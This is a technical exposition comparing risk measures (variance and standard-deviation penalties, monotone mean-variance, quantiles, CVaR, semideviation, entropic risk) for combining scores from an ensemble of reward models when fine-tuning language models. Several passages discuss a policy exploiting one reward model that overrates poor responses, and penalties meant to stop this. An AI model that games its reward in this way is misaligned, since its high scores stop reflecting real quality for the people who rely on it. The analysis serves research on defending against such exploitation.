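For the standard-deviation penalty, the same calculation gives a change of (ε/K) × [1 − k(rᵢ − m)/s]. This is negative when model i's score is more than 1/k standard deviations above the mean. In an ensemble of K models, no score can be more than √(K − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so the penalty is monotone and coherent if k is at most 1/√(K − 1). This limit is one third for ten models and one half for five, and it falls towards zero as the ensemble grows. For the variance penalty, no positive λ guarantees monotonicity unless the scores have a known range.

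In the dual form, the failure shows up as a negative weight. Rockafellar notes that the standard-deviation penalty can also be written as a minimum over weight lists, but some of the weights can be negative. For Upside at k = 1, the minimizing list puts a weight of about 0.133 on each of the nine models that give 1 and a weight of −0.2, in effect a negative probability, on the one model that gives 11. The weighted sum is 1.2 − 2.2 = −1, as in the table.

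Rockafellar also mentions that a rule for handling uncertainty that is not monotone can make a convex optimisation problem non-convex, and so usually harder to solve. This criticism hardly applies to learned rewards, because training a neural network is already a non-convex problem. And if a policy is described directly by its response probabilities, its expected reward under each model is linear in those probabilities, so both penalised totals stay concave even without monotonicity.

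### Capping the high scores

*Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2009) keeps the mean-variance rule wherever it is monotone and replaces it elsewhere with the closest monotone rule. An example in their earlier working paper (2004) shows why an optimiser needs this change. A safe asset always returns 1, and a risky one returns 0.97, 0.99, 1.01, 1.03 or 1.05. The mean-variance investor borrows money and puts 2.08 times their wealth into the risky asset. If the risky asset's best possible return rises from 1.05 to 3 and nothing else changes, the investor cuts that share to 0.06. Under the monotone rule, the share falls only to 1.84 and stays there however high the best return goes. An optimiser with a variance penalty can likewise make a response less probable because one reward model now rates it more highly.

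The corrected rule puts a cap κ on the scores and then applies the ordinary penalty. The cap is the level for which the average shortfall below it is 1/(2λ):

(1/K) × [max(κ − r₁, 0) + … + max(κ − r_K, 0)] = 1/(2λ).

Maccheroni and colleagues write the penalty as θ/2 times the variance, so their θ is 2λ, which equals 1 when λ = 0.5. For Upside, nine of the ten models contribute a shortfall of κ − 1, so the equation becomes 0.9(κ − 1) = 1 and κ is about 2.11. Replacing the 11 with 2.11 gives a mean of 1.11, a variance of 0.11 and a score of about 1.06, which is the peak in the table above. For Downside, κ = 3, which is already the highest value any model gives it, so the cap leaves its score at −2.5. The new ranking is Upside, Safe, Downside.

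*Semimartingale Theory of Monotone Mean–Variance Portfolio Allocation* (Černý, 2019) uses a clearer, equivalent definition, in which the monotone score is the highest mean-variance score reachable by discarding some of the payoff. With Upside, the best choice is to discard 8.89 points from the tenth model's score. This definition ensures monotonicity because discarding reward can turn Upside into Safe, or into anything reachable from Safe, so Upside cannot score lower than Safe.

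The dual form gives a third description. The ordinary variance penalty is the minimum of

w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K + (1/(4λ)) × [K(w₁² + … + w_K²) − 1]

over all weights that sum to 1, including negative ones. The term in brackets is zero for equal weights and grows as the weights become less equal. For Upside at λ = 0.5, the minimum puts a weight of −0.8 on the tenth model. Maccheroni and colleagues take the same minimum but forbid negative weights, and the tenth model's weight becomes zero. This places their rule among the "variational preferences", a generalisation of Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory in which a person can take some probabilities more seriously than others.

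As λ grows, the cap moves down towards the lowest score and the rule approaches the worst case. The uncorrected penalty can fall below the lowest score. However, the corrected rule is neither homogeneous nor superadditive, so λ still depends on the units of the reward. It also ignores everything above the cap, so the score would be the same if the tenth model gave 3 instead of 11.

Designers who want all four axioms can count only the deviations below the mean. In reward terms, one of Rockafellar's examples is

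m − c × √(average squared shortfall below m), with c between 0 and 1.

At c = 1, Upside gets 2 − √0.9, or about 1.05, and Downside gets 2 − √8.1, or about −0.85. The table compares the four rules, all of which are translation invariant.

| Rule | Monotone | Homogeneous | Superadditive | Safe | Upside | Downside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | no | no | no | 1 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
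| Standard-deviation penalty, k = 1 | no | yes | yes | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Monotone mean-variance, λ = 0.5 | yes | no | no | 1 | 1.06 | −2.5 |
| Downside deviation only, c = 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1.05 | −0.85 |

### Disagreement as a warning

The argument so far assumes that any of the ten scores could be the true reward. Someone who uses a variance penalty can reply that the tenth model's 11 is more likely to be a mistake. Hahami and colleagues say the penalty helps stop the policy from exploiting a single model that overrates poor responses. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) applies the same idea to a reward model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response, subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty estimate to keep the policy to responses the reward model can score confidently. If high disagreement is a sign of exploitation, the true reward may be lower than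 all ten scores, and the premise of monotonicity is false.

But the reply fails if the tenth model's score of 11 is wrong and the other nine scores are right, because Upside's true reward is then 1, the same as Safe's, and there is still no reason to rank it lower. The reply works only if the high score is evidence that the other nine are also too high. For example, suppose Upside has probability p of being an exploit with a true reward of −4, and is otherwise worth its mean of 2. Its expected reward is then 2 − 6p, which is below Safe's if p is more than one sixth.

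Ordinary statistics can supply evidence of this kind. Suppose the true rewards of different responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the ensemble mean m equals the true reward plus a normal error whose variance is v, the variance among the models. The best estimate of the true reward is then m/(1 + v), which is 1 for Safe and 2/10 = 0.2 for Upside. Raising the tenth score above 11 lowers the estimate for Upside further. Even a risk-neutral designer would therefore be right to choose Safe, although this violates monotonicity in the ten scores.

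This defence depends on the errors being largely shared. If the ten models made independent errors, the error in their mean would have a variance of only v/10, or 0.9. The estimate for Upside would then be 2/1.9, about 1.05, and Upside would win. But shared errors don't make the models disagree, so v is a reliable guide only if shared errors tend to occur alongside errors that do.

The estimate also never takes Upside below 0, the average for all responses, whereas the variance penalty gives it −2.5 and has no lower limit. For a response with a mean of −2 and the same disagreement, the estimate is −0.2, so disagreement raises the score. The statistical argument supports giving less weight to scores that conflict, but not treating conflict as harmful in itself.

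Optimisation strengthens the reply, because errors account for more of the high scores after a search through thousands of responses than they do in a random sample. In a random sample, the one model that gives a high score may be the only one that recognises a correct but unusual solution. Hahami and colleagues offer an intuition about how often a high outlier marks a bad response, but no experiment. A direct test would collect responses that one model scores far above the rest, have people judge them, and compare them with responses to which every model gives the lower score.

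Accepting the reply also turns λ from a measure of risk aversion into a coefficient in a prediction of the true reward, which the designer should estimate from human judgements instead of choosing by taste. There would be little reason for such a prediction to treat high and low outliers alike. In an illustration by Hahami and colleagues, eight of ten reward models give a suspect response a high score and two flag it, a pattern that looks much more like Downside than Upside. Ensemble members are usually built from the same language model, so an exploit may well raise most of their scores together, in which case the low outlier is the one to worry about.

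A monotone rule can keep much of the protection. If nine models agree and the tenth overrates a response, the mean rises without limit as the tenth score rises. Under the monotone rule with λ = 0.5, the policy can gain only 0.06 points at most from exploiting the tenth model. With K models, all but one of which agree, the maximum gain is 1/(4λ(K − 1)). The uncorrected penalty even pushes the policy away from such responses. That helps if high outliers usually mark bad responses, but otherwise it discards good ones.

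Accepting the reply also means giving up a comparison that requires no probabilities. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its minimum expected utility is at least as high. Choosing Upside over Safe passes both tests when the set consists of all possible weights on the ten reward models. A designer who still prefers Safe must have some other possibility in mind, and can add it to the list. For example, an eleventh case could be that Upside is an exploit worth −4, while Safe is still worth 1. Upside then no longer wins in every case, and a coherent rule that gives the eleventh case enough weight can reject it. The designer has to state how bad an exploit would be and how much weight to give it, both of which a variance penalty leaves implicit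 in λ.

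## What the variance misses in the tail: quantiles and CVaR

Monotonicity rules out ranking Upside below Safe, but it does not determine how Upside should compare with Downside, because each scores higher than the other under some reward models. Giving Upside and Downside the same score is a separate fault, which arises because a rule that uses only the mean and variance cannot distinguish two distributions that share both, even if one contains a rare disaster and the other a rare windfall.

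A response's mean and variance don't limit how low its worst score can be. Suppose a response gets a low score with probability p and an ordinary score otherwise. If its mean is 2 and its variance is 9, the ordinary score must be 2 + 3√(p/(1 − p)) and the low score 2 − 3√((1 − p)/p), which falls without bound as p approaches 0.

| Chance of the low score | Low score | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
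| 1 in 10 (Downside) | −7 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | −27.8 | 2.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −92.8 | 2.09 |

With λ = 0.5, the variance-penalized score is −2.5 for all three responses and for their mirror images, in which the rare score is high (11, 31.8 or 96.8). Changing λ shifts all six penalized scores by the same amount, so no choice of λ can distinguish them.

### Quantiles and CVaR for an ensemble

Two common rules measure the low end of the distribution separately. The α-quantile, which banks call value at risk, is the reward level that the outcome falls below with a chosen probability α. For a finite ensemble, the precise definition is the lowest score z such that at least a fraction α of the models give a score of z or less. If the K scores are sorted as r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_K, this is the score in position ⌈αK⌉.

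Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst α share of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, contrast it with value at risk, which is the smallest loss in those cases. They call CVaR expected shortfall.

If αK is a whole number, one simply averages the αK lowest scores. Otherwise the last model counts only in part:

CVaR_α = [r₁ + … + r_w + (αK − w) r_{w+1}] / (αK), where w is αK rounded down.

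For Downside at α = 0.15, the worst share is one and a half models. The −7 counts in full and one of the 3s counts half, which gives (−7 + 1.5)/1.5, or about −3.67. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) describes this step as splitting a probability atom, which is a single value with positive probability.

CVaR can differ from the average of all scores at or below the quantile. At α = 0.2, Downside's quantile is 3 and all ten scores are at or below 3, so this average is the overall mean, 2. At α = 0.1 it is −7. The average therefore jumps by nine points as α passes 0.1, while CVaR rises gradually. Acerbi and Tasche add that this average can violate subadditivity when the distribution has atoms, as every ensemble's does.

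The running example gives these scores:

| Rule | Safe | Upside | Downside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile, α = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | −7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1 | 1 | −7 |
| Quantile, α = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| CVaR, α = 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At α = 1 the worst share includes every model, so CVaR is the mean. As α shrinks, CVaR falls until it equals the lowest score, as in the worst-case rule. With K models this happens at α = 1/K, and smaller values of α change nothing. For an ensemble of five, like the one Coste and colleagues trained, CVaR is the same as the worst-case rule for any α up to 0.2.

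In its dual form, CVaR is the lowest weighted average of the K models' scores when no model's weight can exceed 1/(αK). At α = 1 the limit is 1/K, so the weights must be equal and CVaR is the mean. With ten models and α = 0.2, the limit is one half, so the CVaR of Downside is half of −7 plus half of 3, or −2. At α = 0.1 the limit is 1, so all the weight goes to the lowest score. Because CVaR has this form, it satisfies all four axioms of coherence.

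### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

CVaR looks awkward to maximize, because any change to a policy or a portfolio can change which cases belong to the worst share. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a way round this. For rewards, their formula is

CVaR_α = the maximum, over all numbers η, of η − (1/α) E[max(η − r, 0)].

Here η is a trial threshold, and the expectation is the average amount by which the scores fall short of it. Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount, and the subtracted term by that amount times the share of models scoring below η, divided by α. The total therefore grows until that share reaches α, so the best threshold is the α-quantile. The maximum is CVaR.

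For Downside at α = 0.2 and η = 3, one model in ten falls short by 10 points, so the average shortfall is 1 and the formula gives 3 − 5 × 1 = −2. With η = 1 it gives 1 − 5 × 0.8 = −3, and with η = 4 it gives 4 − 5 × 2 = −6.

At α = 0.1, every threshold from −7 to 3 attains the maximum of −7. Published definitions of the quantile differ in this case. The definition in the paper by Liu and colleagues gives the lowest of these thresholds, −7, and the one that Acerbi and Tasche use gives the highest, 3. CVaR is −7 under both definitions. Rockafellar traces this to a general fact about optimisation. When the inputs shift slightly, the best attainable value, which here is CVaR, changes much more smoothly than the point that attains it, which here is the quantile.

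With the formula, a designer can search for the best policy and the best threshold at the same time, without first working out which cases are worst. For a fixed η, the quantity to maximize is an ordinary average of a transformed reward. If the scores depend linearly on the decision, the whole problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve at large sizes. Mansini, Ogryczak and Speranza (2007), in *Conditional value at risk and related linear programming models for portfolio optimization*, write it in terms of returns. With K equally credible reward models, one chooses the policy, the threshold η and a shortfall dᵢ for each model to

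maximize η − (d₁ + … + d_K)/(αK), subject to dᵢ ≥ η − rᵢ and dᵢ ≥ 0.

*Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to distributions with atoms, which is the case that matters for ensembles. The linear version applies to learned rewards if the designer chooses probabilities for a fixed list of responses, because a policy's expected reward under each model is then linear in those probabilities.

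The formula still supplies a gradient for neural networks, even though they are not linear. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the responses a policy might give, not to the disagreement between reward models. They train a second network to predict η for each prompt. Training raises this prediction when less than a fraction α of the sampled responses score below it and lowers it when more do. An earlier method ranked the sampled responses and trained on the lowest-scoring ones, which made the optimisation error hard to analyse.

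*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses the same property to steer diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. Once the threshold is fixed, existing sampling methods work with only a change to the values that guide them, but someone has to supply a good threshold. Scoring one response with ten reward models requires none of this, since sorting the ten scores is enough.

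### The blind spot of the quantile

At α = 0.2 the quantile ranks Downside first, with a score of 3. It would still do so if Downside's lowest score were −7,000 instead of −7, because only the second-lowest score counts. The quantile therefore also misses losses in the tail, and is arguably worse in this respect than the variance penalty, which at least lowers Downside's score when the −7 gets worse.

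Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, compare two portfolios worth 1,000 euros each. In the worst 5 per cent of cases, the first always loses exactly 100 euros, while the second loses at least 100 euros, with no upper limit. Both have a value at risk of 100 euros. Value at risk is the smallest loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, though they note that people often describe it as the largest. At the 5 per cent level, it shows no risk for someone who sells insurance against an event with a 3 per cent chance of happening.

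An optimiser makes this worse, because it can improve the quantile by moving losses into the tail, where the quantile doesn't measure their size. Starting from a response that all ten models score at 2, a policy could move to Downside, which scores one point higher under nine models and nine points lower under the tenth. The mean stays at 2, but the quantile at α = 0.2 rises from 2 to 3. Sarykalin and colleagues found a milder effect in a portfolio study, where the largest loss was about 20 per cent greater for the portfolio with the best value at risk than for the one with the best CVaR.

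The quantile ignores how low the rewards below it fall, which also explains why it fails subadditivity. Suppose an answer has two parts, and each part gets 3 from nine models and −7 from one, with the −7 coming from a different model for each part. At α = 0.2, each part has a quantile of 3, for a sum of 6. For the whole answer, eight models give 6 and two give −4, so the quantile is −4. Each part's low score comes from only one model in ten, which is below the 20% cut-off, but together the two low scores reach it. CVaR gives −2 to each part and −4 to the whole, which is consistent with superadditivity.

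An example published by Acerbi and colleagues uses two bonds that never default together. Each pays 100, except for a 3 per cent chance of paying 70 and a 2 per cent chance of paying 90. Measured from the expected payment of 98.9, each bond has a 5 per cent value at risk of 8.9. A portfolio of both has a value at risk of 27.8, more than the sum of 17.8 for the separate bonds, so someone minimizing value at risk would put everything into one bond. Expected shortfall is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair, less than the sum of 41.8, so holding both reduces risk on that measure.

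*Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) describes CVaR as the smallest correction of this fault. In reward terms, CVaR is the highest coherent score that depends only on the distribution and never exceeds the quantile.

A quantile ignores the extreme tail, which Sarykalin and colleagues note is an advantage when the model of that tail is poor, because a single false extreme cannot distort the result. If the −7 comes from a faulty reward model, 3 is the better estimate of Downside's reward. But a low outlier may also come from the only model that detects a real problem. In an illustration by Hahami and colleagues, two of ten models flag a suspect response, and a quantile at α = 0.25 would ignore both flags. The choice also arises in practice, since they mention an existing reward model that learns a whole distribution and trains the policy on its lower quantiles.

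Sarykalin and colleagues compare value at risk and CVaR by who bears the losses. A trader may prefer value at risk, because at worst a huge loss means having to find another job. The company's owner has to cover the loss and will probably prefer CVaR. A designer who has to answer for a model's worst responses is in a position closer to the owner's.

### When the rules agree

If the reward is normally distributed, the tail contains no information beyond the mean and the standard deviation. CVaR is then m − ks with

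k = φ(z_α)/α,

where z_α is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. At α = 0.1, z_α is −1.28 and k is about 1.755. At α = 0.2, k is about 1.40, and at α = 0.05 it is about 2.06. The quantile has the same form with a smaller multiple, 1.28 at α = 0.1.

A designer with a normal posterior over rewards therefore gains nothing by replacing a standard-deviation penalty with CVaR, because a penalty with k = 1.755 gives the same scores as CVaR at α = 0.1. The quantile at about α = 0.04 also gives the same scores, so the choice between CVaR and the quantile does not matter if the levels are matched. The matching levels are further apart when the tails are heavier. In a credit-risk example cited by Sarykalin and colleagues, CVaR at 5 per cent equals value at risk at 1 per cent.

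This is consistent with CVaR being monotone and the standard-deviation penalty not being monotone in general, because the penalty is monotone when rewards are jointly normal. The difference between two such rewards is also normal, and a normal variable that never goes below zero must be constant. So one reward can be at least as good as the other in every case only if it equals the other plus a fixed amount, and the penalty ranks such a pair correctly.

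The variance penalty and CVaR can rank rewards differently even when the rewards are normally distributed. For example, a certain reward of 1 scores 1 under both measures. A normal reward with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 scores 1.5 under the variance penalty at λ = 0.5 but about 0.25 under CVaR at α = 0.1, so the variance penalty ranks it above the certain reward and CVaR ranks it below.

The normal formula is very inaccurate for skewed ensembles. At α = 0.1, it gives a CVaR of about −3.3 for both Upside and Downside, whose actual CVaRs are 1 and −7.

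*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) identifies another case in which the choice makes little difference. It deals with language-model workflows that usually succeed but occasionally fail badly, and measures them by their average return over the worst runs. If results below the maximum are rarer than α, the worst share contains all of them plus some perfect runs. CVaR then moves exactly with the mean. Applied to scores with a maximum M, the relation is

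CVaR_α = M − (M − m)/α.

Downside at α = 0.2 fits this pattern, with 3 − 1/0.2 = −2. CVaR ranks responses in the same order as the plain average when nearly all the reward models give those responses the same top mark.

### Two objections to CVaR

One objection to CVaR is that it ignores everything above the threshold. Upside ties with Safe at every α up to 0.9, although it is never worse and is ten points better under one model. The tie does not violate monotonicity, which only requires that Upside score no lower than Safe, but it discards the information that Upside is better under that model.

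The usual remedy is to average CVaR with the mean:

(1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR_α, with w between 0 and 1.

*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* uses this objective, stated in terms of costs. With w = 0.5 and α = 0.2, Upside gets 1.5, Safe gets 1 and Downside gets 0, which is the order most people would probably choose. The mixture is coherent because, as Rockafellar shows, any weighted average of coherent measures is coherent. If w is below 1, every model has some weight, so a higher score from any of them raises the total.

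One can also combine CVaRs at several levels. Mansini and colleagues consider a single CVaR too crude to express many attitudes to risk and recommend a weighted sum of a few. Sarykalin and colleagues regard such mixtures as the most promising option for risk management. A mixture answers the objection that a single CVaR is too crude, but it requires more parameters.

The other objection is that there is no obvious way to choose α. Liu and colleagues think that no single value is likely to suit all applications and users, since medical advice calls for more caution than creative writing. They therefore train one policy that takes α as an input, so users can set it when they use the model. In their experiments, this policy nearly matched policies trained separately for each value of α, and feeding α into the model's parameters controlled its caution more reliably than writing α in the prompt.

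That works when α represents a preference about how bad an occasional response may be. For reward uncertainty, α also represents a belief, which users are poorly placed to supply. One way to choose α is through the weight limit 1/(αK). Equal weights are only a convention, so a designer with ten reward models can decide the highest probability that any one of them could have. If that is one half, α = 0.2. This is still a judgement, but it has a clearer meaning than λ and doesn't depend on the units of the reward.

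The exact value of α often doesn't matter. In the running example, any α below 0.5 puts Downside last. For rare disasters, however, the choice of α can change the ranking. Among the responses in the first table, CVaR at α = 0.1 is −7 for the 1-in-10 disaster, −0.71 for the 1-in-100 disaster and 1.15 for the 1-in-1,000 disaster. CVaR rises because, with the variance fixed at 9, a larger loss has to be so much rarer that it contributes less to the tail average. The 1-in-1,000 response therefore beats Safe even though it could score −92.8. Lowering α to 0.05 cuts its CVaR to about 0.2 and puts Safe ahead. But an ensemble of ten equally weighted models cannot represent a 1-in-1,000 chance.

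### Stochastic dominance and semideviation

We can avoid choosing α by asking which comparisons hold at every level. Response X dominates response Y in the second-order sense if, for every target t, the average shortfall E[max(t − r, 0)] is no larger for X than for Y, and smaller for at least one target. Mansini and colleagues state the equivalent condition that the CVaR of X is at least as high as that of Y for every α. When X dominates Y, everyone who prefers higher rewards and dislikes risk will prefer X, whatever their exact utility function.

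Upside dominates Safe in this sense. But neither Upside nor Downside dominates the other, because Upside has the higher CVaR when α is below 0.5 and Downside does when α is between 0.5 and 1. For example, someone who gains nothing from rewards above 3 would value Upside at 1.2 and Downside at 2. The tail objection therefore shows only that a rule should be able to separate the two responses, since risk aversion alone does not determine which one it should prefer.

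A reasonable minimum requirement is that a rule never rank a dominated option higher than one that dominates it. *On Mean-Risk Models Consistent with Stochastic Dominance* (Ogryczak and Opolska-Rutkowska, 2004) shows how easily rules that penalise spread can violate this requirement. A portfolio that returns 3 or 5 per cent is plainly better than one that returns 1 per cent for certain, but any measure of spread assigns risk only to the first, so a large enough penalty ranks the worse portfolio higher.

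Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, proved that penalties on shortfalls below the mean avoid this problem if their weight is at most 1. The standard semideviation is the square root of the average squared shortfall, and subtracting it from the mean gives the earlier scores of about 1.05 for Upside and about −0.85 for Downside. Markowitz had suggested using the square of the semideviation, called the semivariance, in 1959. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* treats higher powers of the shortfall, again with a limit of 1 on the weight.

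Limiting the weight to at most 1 keeps the score from dropping below the lowest score in the ensemble, because the standard semideviation is never larger than the biggest shortfall below the mean. If X is at least as good as Y under every model, then X − Y is never negative, so its score is at least 0. By superadditivity, the score of X is at least the sum of the scores of Y and X − Y, and therefore at least the score of Y. With a weight of 1.2, this is no longer guaranteed. Upside's score falls to about 0.86, and Safe scores higher.

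A rule can be consistent with dominance and still fail to separate disasters from windfalls. The absolute semideviation, which is the average shortfall below the mean, also meets the requirement at weights up to 1. But it equals half the mean absolute deviation, which treats deviations above and below the mean alike, and it gives Upside and Downside 1.1 each. The same happens with Gini's mean difference, half the average gap between two scores drawn at random. Squaring the shortfalls before averaging them distinguishes Upside from Downside.

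Mean minus standard semideviation is a sensible compromise. It uses every score, requires no α, satisfies all four axioms and has a natural upper limit on its weight. Ogryczak and Opolska-Rutkowska show that for symmetric distributions, even the ordinary standard-deviation penalty is consistent with dominance for k up to 1, while the variance penalty is not.

The rule barely responds to the size of a rare disaster. With a weight of 1, the responses in the first table score 2 − 3√(1 − p), which gives −0.85, −0.98 and −1.00. These scores clearly separate each disaster from the matching windfall, but they hardly distinguish a possible outcome of −7 from one of −92.8.

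## Entropic risk and its link to the variance penalty

Entropic risk responds strongly to the size of a rare disaster, because it gives each score a weight that grows exponentially as the score falls. For a response with scores r₁, …, r_K from equally credible reward models, the entropic score is

S_β = −β log[(exp(−r₁/β) + … + exp(−r_K/β)) / K].

The parameter β has the same units as the reward, and a smaller β makes the rule more cautious. S_β is also the certain reward that someone with the exponential utility 1 − exp(−κr), where κ = 1/β, would accept in place of the uncertain one. Föllmer and Weber cite Bruno de Finetti's classical result that, among all scores that come from expected utility in this way, only the entropic score and its limit, the mean, satisfy translation invariance.

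### An adversary who pays for every change

Hahami and colleagues derive the formula from a game against an imaginary adversary. The designer believes in a distribution p of rewards, which for an ensemble puts weight 1/K on each model. The adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

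S_β = the minimum, over all Q, of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p).

For an ensemble, Q is a list of weights w₁, …, w_K that sum to 1, and the adversary minimizes

w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K + β[w₁ log(Kw₁) + … + w_K log(Kw_K)].

Adding a little weight to model i changes this total at the rate rᵢ + β log(Kwᵢ) + β. At the minimum the rate must be the same for every model, since otherwise the adversary could gain by moving weight from one model to another. So log wᵢ equals −rᵢ/β plus a constant, and

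wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/β) / [exp(−r₁/β) + … + exp(−r_K/β)].

This reweighting is an exponential tilt towards low rewards. If one model's score is β points lower than another's, it gets about 2.7 times as much weight.

Let C be the average of exp(−rⱼ/β) over the ensemble. Then log(Kwᵢ) = −rᵢ/β − log C, so the adversary's penalty is −(w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) − β log C. The first term cancels the expected reward under the weights w, which leaves −β log C as the entropic score.

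With Downside at β = 1, the adversary puts 99.96 per cent of the weight on the model that gives −7. The adversary's penalty for this shift is about 2.30 points, so the score is about −4.70. With Upside, the adversary does best by removing nearly all the weight from the model that gives 11. Its penalty is then about 0.105, and the score is 1.105.

The adversary can only reweight scores that some model gives, because putting probability on any other value makes the KL penalty infinite. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) calls this the "blind spot" of a closely related measure, which ignores losses in states with zero believed probability. The entropic score, like the variance penalty, therefore offers no protection against an error shared by the whole ensemble of reward models.

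### The variance penalty as a truncated series

The entropic score can be expanded in cumulants, a sequence of numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first cumulant is the mean m and the second is the variance v. The third, κ₃, is the average cubed deviation from the mean, and the fourth, κ₄, is the average fourth power of the deviation minus 3v². By definition,

log E[exp(tr)] = mt + vt²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + κ₄t⁴/24 + …

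Setting t = −1/β and multiplying by −β gives

S_β = m − v/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − κ₄/(24β³) + …

The third term, which a variance penalty leaves out, raises a response's overall score when its unusual scores are high and lowers it when they are low.

The main result of Hahami and colleagues follows from this expansion. As β goes to infinity, every term after the first vanishes and the score becomes the mean. As β goes to zero, the tilt puts all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. Keeping only the first two terms gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), which is exact for normal rewards because their cumulants are zero from the third onwards. The mean, worst-case and variance-penalty rules, which Coste and colleagues tested as separate heuristics, therefore belong to one family.

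Other rules share this link to the variance, however. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, consider adversaries whose changes to the distribution are penalized by any smooth measure of divergence, such as KL. When the penalty is large, the score is always the mean minus a multiple of the variance, plus smaller terms that involve skewness and kurtosis. The success of a small variance penalty is therefore no evidence for the entropic rule over the others.

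Hahami and colleagues illustrate the limits of the truncation with the ten-member ensemble in which eight models score a suspect response highly and two flag it. As β falls, the exact score moves from the mean towards the lowest score in the ensemble but never below it. The truncated score stays close to the exact score at first, then drops below the lowest score in the ensemble.

Suppose a share q of the models give the low score and the rest give a score d points higher. The truncated score is then below the lowest score whenever β is less than qd/2. If two models in ten give the low score, this limit is d/10. Downside has q = 0.1 and d = 10, so its limit is 0.5. Upside has q = 0.9 and the same d, so its limit is 4.5. The variance penalty therefore breaks down at a much higher β for the rare windfall than for the rare disaster.

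The reason is that the dual form of the variance penalty allows negative weights. The KL term rules them out because it contains log wᵢ, which is undefined for negative weights.

### The running example

Safe scores 1 at every β. The other two responses score as follows, with λ = 1/(2β) in each row.

| β | λ | Variance penalty, Upside and Downside | Entropic, Upside | Entropic, Downside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
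| 10 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 1.30 | −0.93 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 1.11 | −4.70 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −43 | 1.01 | −6.77 |

At β = 10, the variance penalty approximates the entropic score fairly well. At β = 1, it scores Upside 3.6 points too low and Downside 2.2 points too high. Upside's entropic score is higher than Safe's at every β, while Downside's is lower than Safe's when β is below about 6.6.

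Adding more terms does not fix the approximation at β = 1. The first four terms for Upside are 2 − 4.5 + 12 − 17.25, and the series converges for this ensemble only if β is above about 2.6. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the truncated formula as the default for small ensembles, because so few models give poor estimates of the higher cumulants. Those poor estimates are a reason to distrust corrections for skewness, but they don't make the truncated value of −2.5 a good score for Upside.

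Every weight in the tilt is positive, so raising any model's score raises the entropic score. The monotone mean-variance rule of Maccheroni and colleagues lacks this property because it ignores everything above its cap. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares a payoff of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, with one of 1, 2, 3 or 5. With λ = 1, the monotone rule caps both payoffs at 2.5, so it gives them the same score.

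The entropic score with β = 0.5 gets the order right, but the two scores, 1.6206 and 1.6215, are so close that they are also nearly a tie for an optimiser. Wang and colleagues solve this problem by setting a minimum for every weight, so that an extra point from any model adds at least a fixed amount to the total. A designer who wants to reward Upside for its 11 would need a similar minimum, since at β = 1 the tilt gives the tenth model a weight of about five in a million.

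### Should β equal the KL coefficient?

Hahami and colleagues set β equal to τ, the coefficient of the KL penalty. This gives the variance penalty a coefficient of λ = 1/(2τ), so λ needs no separate tuning. They say they do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the two parameters have different roles. τ limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy, while β limits how far the adversary can move from the believed rewards. A designer could instead set β to a multiple of τ, using a smaller multiple for more pessimism.

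Tying β to τ has one practical advantage. A designer who changes the units of the reward has to rescale τ anyway, and β changes with it, so the penalty needs no separate adjustment.

Setting β = τ also makes the resulting policy easy to describe. If reward model i were known to be right, the best policy would multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(rᵢ/τ) and rescale the results to sum to 1. Averaging the rewards is equivalent to using the geometric mean of these K factors, while the entropic score uses their harmonic mean, which a single small factor can greatly reduce.

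But tying β to τ can make the penalty far stronger than the designer intended. With τ = 0.05, λ is 10, twenty times the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-n sampling. Under the truncated formula, the logarithm of the factor for each response is m/τ − v/(2τ²), so halving τ doubles the weight on the mean and quadruples the weight on the variance. Some increase makes sense, since a smaller τ lets the policy move further from the responses on which people compared the models, but the derivation doesn't show that this increase is the right one. Best-of-n sampling has no τ, so the designer has to choose β another way.

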